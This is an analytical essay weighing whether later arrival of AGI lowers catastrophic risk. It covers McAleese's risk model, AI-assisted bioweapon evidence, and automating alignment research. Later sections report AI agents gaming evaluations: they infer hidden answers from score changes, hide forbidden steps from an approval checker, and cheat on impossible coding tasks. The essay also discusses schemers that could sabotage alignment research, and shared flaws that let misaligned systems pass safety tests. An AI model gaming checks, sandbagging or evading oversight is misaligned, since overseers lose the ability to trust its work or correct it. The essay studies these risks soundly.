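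Forethought expects that a longer wait would let AI tools spread gradually and improve government decisions and defences against biological weapons. But their spread might also give more people the means to make such weapons and to flood public debate with falsehoods. Forethought weakly believes that the benefits are larger.

### Early work on the wrong problem

Much of what researchers do years in advance may turn out to be useless. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, and then learns that this was the wrong part of the problem or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The median expert in a survey he cited gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which left many years for later research.

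The field's short history gives this some support. In the conference count, the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to fool a model. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on deceptive behaviour and on how to monitor AI systems has since grown from almost nothing. The older work wasn't necessarily wasted, but few people in 2020 could have listed the questions researchers now work on.

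*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) builds a similar idea into a model. In the model, safety research progresses at a moderate rate before AGI because nobody has the real system to study. Once AGI exists, progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. Bostrom assumed these rates, so they are not evidence, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. If it is right, a year of waiting now adds much less safety than a year between building AGI and deploying it.

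Ord answered his own objection by arguing that some early work keeps its value whatever AGI turns out to look like. Training researchers, raising money and working out which questions matter are all useful later, and he guessed that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. Another reply is that if AGI arrives later, researchers get extra early years as well as the productive final years with systems close to AGI. The extra years still help, though each may be worth little and the case for a long timeline is weaker than a count of person-years suggests.

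### Effort follows the forecast

Donors may be giving at current levels only because they expect AGI soon. Coefficient Giving's spending rose about sixfold in two years, and the first reason it gives for its urgency is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did. Its head of AI grantmaking has also shortened their own timeline. So someone who imagines AGI in 2045 can't assume nearly two decades of safety work at 2026 levels.

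Future funding depends even more directly on how well AI companies do. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold charitable assets worth about $370 billion, most of it tied to the value of the two companies. Paying out a tenth each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes, including safety. If AI progress disappointed investors, AGI would look further away and these assets would also lose value.

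Extra years add less total funding if most of the spending comes shortly before AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that donors spend $1 billion a year during the last three years before AGI and $100 million in every earlier year. They would spend $3 billion in total if AGI is three years away and $4 billion if it is thirteen years away, so the extra decade adds only a third. At a constant $1 billion a year, the extra decade would raise the total from $3 billion to $13 billion.

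Quiet years can still matter more than their budgets suggest. The number of technical staff rose from 2010 onwards, slowly at first, while surveyed experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Some of the organisations that can now absorb large grants date from before the rush. Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, started in 2021, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Money that arrives in the last three years achieves more if people spent the previous ten building organisations that can use it. The invented figures also depend on people being able to tell when AGI is three years off. If they can't, the late surge may never come, and the steady early work would be most of the preparation.

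It also matters why AGI arrives late. If progress stalled, donors and ambitious students would probably lose interest. If governments deliberately held AGI back, they presumably did so because they were worried, and the attention would be more likely to last.

### Capability research gets the years too

People who don't work on safety would also use the extra time. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. That share is probably out of date, since safety's share in the conference count rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% by 2026. The companies look more lopsided. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, describes investment in safety jobs as a rounding error compared with spending on making systems more powerful. According to Mentat,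 the column puts safety staff at a blended 3.4% across four companies but never defines a safety role.

But this objection partly double-counts the speed of capability research, which the arrival date already reflects. If AGI arrives in 2045 instead of 2028, capability researchers have taken seventeen years longer to reach the same point, and safety researchers have had those extra years to prepare. The risk depends on how far safety work has got by then. That depends on the size of the safety problem as well as the field's share of researchers, so 2% of researchers could be enough and half could be too few.

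A narrower version of the objection is correct. Whatever slows capability research may also slow safety research, because researchers in both fields run experiments on the same models and compete for the same chips. If AGI comes late because experiments turn out to be expensive or the science is unexpectedly hard, safety researchers may learn less in each extra year than they do in a year now, but they may learn more if the delay comes from companies choosing to put people and computing power into safety instead.

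### When an extra year lowers the risk

In the toy model of serial research, the project takes 25 years, so an extra year matters only if it moves AGI from 24 years away to 25. If AGI is 10 years away, an extra year still leaves too little time, and if it is 30 years away, the project will finish without the extra year. Real researchers don't know how long their longest chain of problems will take, so an extra year raises their chance of finishing in time.

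More preparation time is most likely to prevent a catastrophe when AGI is close and the work is well under way. Researchers can then study systems much like the one they will have to align, people trained one year can supervise others the next, and regulators may be months away from being able to enforce an existing law. Frontier developers must also use what the researchers find for the extra time to prevent a catastrophe.

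An extra year of preparation lowers the risk only a little if it comes long before AGI, when few people are paying attention and nobody knows what the final system will look like. Delaying AGI from 2050 to 2051 therefore probably wouldn't help much. But if theory is the bottleneck, an early year of slow thinking may help as much as a late one.

An extra year of preparation may make no difference. Ordinary precautions might be enough without it, as they were in a tenth of the futures Lifland described in 2022. Alignment might be so hard that no realistic delay would solve it. AI systems might do nearly all the useful research in the last few months, regardless of when those months come. Or the answers might already exist, and hurried developers might ignore them in 2029 just as they would have in 2028.

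## A model of years gained and dangers met while waiting

Something else could destroy humanity while researchers prepare for superintelligence, so a fair comparison of early and late arrival has to weigh that risk against the benefits of preparation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) tries to do this with a few numbers. The paper covers all existential risks, meaning extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and its timelines are for the arrival of superintelligence, not AGI.

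### State risk and step risk

McAleese starts from the distinction between state risks and step risks in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up the longer the world stays in a dangerous condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

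McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk. Soon after it arrives, it has either caused a catastrophe or is aligned, and an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove every other threat. Delay gives researchers time to make the step safer, but state risks accumulate in the meantime, and humanity may have to face other dangerous technologies without a superintelligence to help.

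### McAleese's numbers

The model starts from the risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022. McAleese thought this risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, but he assumed a serious effort to reduce it. Since researchers had made only a limited effort by 2022, McAleese chose 50%.

McAleese then guessed that each year of alignment research would lower this risk by about one percentage point, or equivalently that solving the whole problem would take about fifty years. Diminishing returns might slow this progress, and a growing field with more realistic systems to study might speed it up, but McAleese guessed that progress would be roughly linear overall.

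The estimates for the other risks come from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts all natural risks combined at about 1 in 10,000 a century. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. These state risks add up to roughly 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. One percentage point a year is about 300 times as much, so McAleese thought that if humanity faced only these risks, it could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

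Other new technologies are a bigger worry. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and chances of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two categories of other man-made risk. Together these risks come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that an earlier superintelligence might lower total risk if these dangers were larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

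But comparing totals for the century is misleading, because the effect of a delay depends on how much each risk changes during the extra years. Spread evenly, 8% a century is a little under 0.1% a year, far less than the one percentage point a year by which McAleese expects alignment research to reduce AI risk. An even spread is doubtful, since these are step risks, which arise when somebody invents the technology. If dangerous biotechnology is due in 2035, the world faces that danger whether superintelligence arrives in 2045 or 2055. Whatever slows AI may also slow biotechnology.

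### Arrival ten years earlier

For a given arrival date, let *p* be the risk from superintelligence itself and *w* the chance that some other catastrophe comes first. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the arrival, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)

On McAleese's straight line, *p* is 42% for arrival in 2030 and 32% for arrival in 2040. Over the intervening ten years, state risks add about 0.03% and the other technologies, with their risk spread evenly, add about 0.9%. Total risk for the later date is 1 − 0.991 × 0.68, or 32.6%, so arrival in 2030 carries 9.4 points more risk. The dangers of waiting offset only about 0.6 of the 10 points gained from preparation.

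An extra year of waiting lowers total risk if *p* falls by more than that year's new danger multiplied by (1 − *p*). The danger is multiplied by (1 − *p*) because a disaster during the wait makes no difference in futures where superintelligence would have been fatal anyway. McAleese compares the two yearly figures directly, which slightly overstates the risk added by waiting.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that AI risk falls in a straight line. The table changes only how fast AI risk falls, and keeps the 50% starting point and the dangers met while waiting the same.

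| How AI risk falls after 2022 | AI risk, 2030 arrival | AI risk, 2040 arrival | Total risk, 2040 arrival | Change in total risk if arrival is in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point a year | 42.0% | 32.0% | 32.6% | +9.4 points |
| Halves every ten years | 28.7% | 14.4% | 15.1% | +13.6 points |
| 0.02 points a year | 49.8% | 49.6% | 50.1% | −0.3 points |

If risk halves every ten years, the next few years of research reduce it more than McAleese supposed, and later years reduce it much less. Moving arrival from 2060 to 2050 would add 2.7 points of risk, compared with 9.2 if risk fell in a straight line. By about 2075, another year of waiting would add as much danger as it removed.

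In the last row, where alignment research achieves almost nothing, an earlier arrival of superintelligence lowers total risk slightly. On Ord's figures, ten years of waiting can't add more than about 0.9 percentage points of risk unless it also makes superintelligence more dangerous.

McAleese considered ways that could happen but didn't quantify them. A war between great powers, or tension over resources in a warmer world, might wreck the cooperation that careful development needs. Cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford safety staff, and if a personal computer were ever enough, AI could become a state risk. But genetic engineering might produce people better able to solve alignment. All of these would make the yearly change in risk vary, and McAleese's figure of one point a year is only a rough guess even without them.

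McAleese argued that an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten was good enough. That is reasonable for judging whether the benefit of a delay outweighs the state risks, because the gap between them is 300-fold, but not for deciding how much more to worry about an early arrival. Ten fewer years of research add ten percentage points of AI risk if research lowers the risk by one point a year, but only one point if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point a year. Lifland's 2022 table implies that AI risk falls by between a third and two-thirds of a point a year over the periods up to 2060, though not all of that comes from alignment research.

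Bostrom also finds that the best launch date depends on how fast safety work proceeds. In his model, very fast progress favours an early launch because a short wait captures most of the benefit, and very slow progress does too because a long wait achieves little. But he counts ordinary deaths from age and disease as a harm of waiting. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which implies a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, nearly 800 times McAleese's state risks. Someone could accept his case for launching early and still think an early launch makes catastrophe more likely.

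### Which dangers count as AI catastrophe

Total risk is also the wrong quantity for estimating AI catastrophe alone. An asteroid that wiped out humanity in 2035 would not be an AI catastrophe, and it would prevent one in 2040. Such dangers slightly lower the chance of AI catastrophe if superintelligence arrives late. On the straight line, the chance of AI catastrophe is 42% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 31.7% if it arrives in 2040. The claim that early AI would save humanity from nuclear war may therefore be a reason to lower an estimate of total risk, but not of the risk from AI.

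Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. If attackers could make a pathogen only with help from a model weaker than AGI, then AI is one of the causes, and a longer wait for AGI may leave more years for such an attack. Two restrictions lower the estimate. It should include only the danger that AI adds, since terrorists and careless laboratories would exist without it. It should also include only pandemics that cause human extinction, and even one that killed many millions of people would fall far short of that.

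Forecasters disagree about how dangerous biological threats are. Ord rates engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both the 89 superforecasters and the 80 experts considered biological threats less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons.

### Evidence on biological misuse

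*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

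Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

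So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Still, the trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 AI did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

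Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the result surprised most of them. The forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. They had also given a 0.3% chance that in 2028 people would cause an outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After seeing the results, they lowered this to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median would be 0.7%.

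An earlier survey of 46 experts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a larger effect from stronger AI. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attackers who act alone. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

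Models have improved a lot since the trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model past the first could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a model past the second could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had passed the first threshold but not the second. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

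The company decided in November that Mythos 5.2 hadn't passed the second threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team using the model produced a plan that graders scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". But in a test involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

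Trained scientists may be a bigger concern than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but safeguards can lapse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says the company disclosed that lapse in its own risk report.

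A rough calculation shows how much this could change an estimate of AI catastrophe. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the experts' forecast, and that one such epidemic in a hundred ends in extinction. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and probably too high for the epidemics the forecasters had in mind. AI then adds 0.012 percentage points a year to the risk of extinction, or about 0.12 over ten years. On McAleese's straight-line estimate, alignment research would remove about eighty times as much risk over the same period. Misuse would add more risk than alignment research removes only if the research accomplished very little, or if models became far more dangerous in attackers' hands than the forecast assumes.

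Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because of new bioweapons. The danger added by a longer wait therefore depends on what AI can do during that time. If AI improved slowly and then stopped just short of AGI, attackers might have much more capable tools for years. An early AGI would shorten that period only if it brought better defences or tighter control over who could use it, since attackers would want to use AGI too.

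## Whether calendar time matters once AI does alignment research

McAleese's straight line implies that every year of alignment research adds about the same amount. That would be badly wrong if AI systems end up doing most of the research. Once a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI that does alignment research as well as a good human researcher, those copies might achieve more in a few months than the field has in its whole history. The years before that would then add little, whether there were two or twenty. Success would depend on how long people have with AI systems that are strong enough to do the research but still weak enough to manage.

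Hadshar and Lintz relied partly on this idea to argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. If most useful safety work happens during takeoff, it could make sense to trade some months before AGI for extra months of takeoff. Their plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next assumes that building a good assistant is much easier than solving alignment, and that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it.

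Someone who replied to them guessed that a pause adds about six months at today's level of AI for every three months it removes at a higher level. At that ratio, moving fast is better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Moving fast must also lengthen takeoff, and whether it does depends on what determines takeoff's speed.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is the fullest treatment of automated alignment research. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to work out, unaided, how to build an aligned superintelligence, but now considers that the wrong question. A nearer goal is what Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. It can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and once it exists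 the remaining work should go much faster. Carlsmith had earlier argued more broadly, in *AI for AI safety*, for using the labour of the most advanced AI systems to improve safety. Neither essay treats automation as a reason to want AGI early. Carlsmith worries that if AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast, human researchers will be too slow and too few, and automation may be the only way to get the work done.

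### Fifty thousand researcher-years in six months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on alignment for the five years before AGI, for a total of 5,000 researcher-years. After AGI arrives, developers run AI systems equivalent to 100,000 researchers for six months, until their next systems become too powerful to manage. This adds 50,000 researcher-years. If AGI comes five years sooner and the human work never happens, the total falls from 55,000 to 50,000, a loss of only 9%.

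This sum ignores any work that has to be done in order, and even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for a training run to finish or for a person to approve the next step. If AI can't speed up a share *s* of the work, and does the rest *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose AI does four-fifths of alignment research 50 times faster but can't speed up the rest. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50), or about 4.6, so six months of automated research yields a little over two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Faster AI would barely help, because the speed-up can't exceed five unless AI also speeds up the remaining fifth.

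The five human years now look much more valuable because they supply more than two-thirds of the total progress (5 of 7.3 years). In the table, the share of the work that AI can't speed up varies, and the rest always goes 50 times faster.

| Share of work AI can't speed up | Speed-up | Progress in six months, in years at the old pace | Share of all progress lost without the five human years |
|---|---|---|---|
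| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 68% |
| 8% | 10.2 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 1% | 33.6 | 16.8 | 23% |

Six months of AI research can match the five years of human research only if the part AI can't speed up is about 8% of the work or less. In the top row of the table, a month during takeoff is worth slightly less than two months now, and trading one for the other at the commenter's rate is no longer worthwhile.

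The formula may be too strict, because it assumes that no amount of other work can replace the slow part. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly reasoned that faster coding at Anthropic can raise output only up to a limit if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling.

A less strict assumption is that researchers and computing power can partly substitute for each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour to the power 0.55, times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If alignment research followed the same rule, going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 on the same chips would make it about 12.6 times faster. Six months would then yield 6.3 years of progress, compared with five from the human researchers. Here too, the AI systems' tenfold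 advantage in researcher-years produces only about 26% more progress.

### What AI can do for AI research today

The estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. METR also reported that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the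 most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

Knowing what currently slows the research would help most in estimating *s*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's finding for themselves.

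The public figures still give a rough idea of how much gets lost between faster researchers and faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so to double overall progress, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter about equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
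- Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more speed still.

Cotra tentatively infers that researchers now work about ten times as fast, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. If alignment research faces similar bottlenecks, researchers working ten times as fast would make only one year of progress in six months.

Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and allowing for that cuts AI's share from METR's 80% to less than half. If he is right, a large number of AI researchers would achieve much less for alignment unless they also got chips.

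*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also tested directly how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. To separate judgement from programming, a person or a model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them on one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and only the best human attempt counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, though the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, each doubling took 14 months.

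This matters for calendar time because the experiments ran one after another. As Jaffe and Sherburn explain, a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. A model that needs half as many rounds therefore shortens the part of the work that extra copies can't. But the quality of the final results, ignoring the computing power used, shows no such acceleration and has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback.

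AI did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of their papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

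The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed sensible directions, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

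Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The main agents also ran on Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that beat the experts in *TasteVal*. But the difference in model age probably doesn't fully explain the contrast between the two studies. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) found that people still play a pivotal part in research with AI agents, particularly in coming up with ideas.

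### Trials on alignment problems

Two trials this year tested AI on alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

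The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had applied it poorly.

The second trial covered ten faults that developers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five agents at a time look for training methods to reduce one of these faults in a small model. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

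For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, and starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

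Chen and colleagues also had a Claude model devise further training for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's alignment scores, though only on the ten faults in the study. Some alignment work on large models may therefore be ready to automate now.

Teams that included Anthropic staff ran both trials, and both trials used problems with a score. On such problems, *s* may already be small. If a plan relies on AI for alignment research generally, the average *s* depends on how much of that research has no score.

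### Alignment work is harder to check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In much capability research, they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, and they have a good record of settling such questions. In philosophy and long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and their record is much worse. Carlsmith regards a lot of alignment research as ordinary science but thinks some of it resembles philosophy.

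The harder part of alignment research includes the final decision about whether a new system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing this research could get that decision wrong even if none of them meant harm. Developers can't directly test whether a very powerful system would seize control when it had the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and analysis of the network's internals, and judge how much it proves as a whole.

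Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10% chance of passing a misaligned system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. If they share a flaw and always fail together, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be more common in research done by AI, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. A hundred thousand AI researchers could therefore produce a lot of evidence that is much weaker than it appears.

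They also expect people to miss more of the mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors would also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

In most sciences, later experiments expose errors, but an error about whether a superintelligence is safe might come to light only after someone had deployed it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that a company can judge capability research by objective results such as revenue and can recover from a failed attempt, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement and might allow no second attempt. The commenter thought capability research might simply be easier to automate, whatever people do to prepare.

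Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because doubts about the quality of AI's work would also slow the automation of capability research and other sciences, giving companies a commercial reason to resolve them. He also thinks people could start with the research they can check by experiment or formal proof, and use a huge amount of it to get better at judging the rest. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such methods are the leading candidates, but say there has been minimal progress on getting AI to do the hardest-to-check work reliably.

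### The assistants may be misaligned

Carlsmith points out that schemers, AI systems that strategically pursue a hidden goal, might sabotage alignment research or hold back good ideas while appearing to try. He sees some chance that scheming won't arise in the systems people want to use, or that developers will detect and prevent it. A last resort would be to get good research out of schemers anyway, which he calls "quite scary" because it would require very reliable ways of checking their work.

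Agents already cheat, usually in cruder ways. Those in the weak-to-strong trial worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the agents' tricks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In some of those runs, the agent hid a forbidden step from the program that approved its methods. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. These cases show that a high score from an AI doing research can mean very little until somebody has checked how the AI got it, though they aren't good evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

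Another reply to Carlsmith raised a problem with training. Developers will probably teach AI to handle long projects by rewarding it for results that people eventually approve of. That may work for most jobs, since people can penalise a bad result, but after a successful takeover they would no longer be able to penalise the AI.

Errors can also accumulate if each generation of AI aligns the next. If each safety assessment had, for illustration, a 5% chance of clearing a misaligned successor, the chance of at least one such mistake over five generations would be 23%. Doing the research faster with AI doesn't by itself lower these chances, but they might fall if people spent longer learning to detect misalignment before relying on AI for the research.

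Carlsmith argues that an AI able to take control from humanity would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts. Somebody would therefore have systems capable of doing this research for at least a while before any takeover, though they might not be able to get honest work out of them.

### The same labour speeds up capabilities

Developers can also use AI to do capability research. Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast and alignment research one and a half times as fast. In six months, capability research would then make what used to be a year's progress, while alignment research would make what used to be nine months' progress. That is a quarter less alignment progress for the same gain in capability.

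Carlsmith describes this as two feedback loops, one in which AI improves AI and another in which AI makes AI safer. The frightening case is that only the first is automated, while the second is still limited by how fast people work. To judge which loop is benefiting more, outsiders would want to know how developers divide their computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this split at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

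A developer could pause improvements to its models and use them for alignment research instead. That would extend the six months in the example to a year or more before a stronger system arrived. Carlsmith considers this restraint extremely important, because even an excellent AI researcher won't help enough if its developer gives it too little time or computing power.

The length of that period may depend on when AGI arrives. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, people will have only limited time to use controlled AGI labour before superintelligence. If it happens around 2045, they might be able to use a substantial amount of this labour, because takeoff would probably be slower. In the earlier example, extending the period from six months to twelve would add 50,000 researcher-years, ten times what 1,000 people do in five years. So someone who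 thinks that human work before AGI hardly matters may still have reason to think a late arrival is safer. OpenAI's side would reply that takeoff would be slower if AGI arrived early.

### What earlier human work would still buy

Besides doing research that AI might later replace, people can make later AI labour more productive. If they found faster and more reliable ways to check results, and this cut the share of the work that AI can't speed up from 20% to 8%, the same six months of automated research would yield 5.1 years of progress instead of 2.3. This kind of preparation becomes more valuable as AI gets better at research, until AI can do the checking too.

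The trials show some of what that preparation involves. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from generating and testing ideas to designing metrics on which agents can improve without exploiting flaws. Chen and colleagues accepted a test only after extensive checks, used three to five different tests for each fault, and kept another hidden from the agents. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. *Aligning Autoresearch* adds that current agents are not good enough at finding where another system has cheated, so developers can't yet leave this job to them.

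An AI also needs examples of good alignment research to learn from, and experts to correct it. Carlsmith notes that the field is young and has few such examples or experts. More years of human research would supply both, even if AI later redid most of that research. Broad research directions may also help. In the weak-to-strong trial, agents that each started with a different direction progressed faster and further than agents that chose their own, most of which soon settled on the same few approaches. Chen and colleagues did not see this benefit from specific human ideas, so a long list of detailed proposals might not help much.

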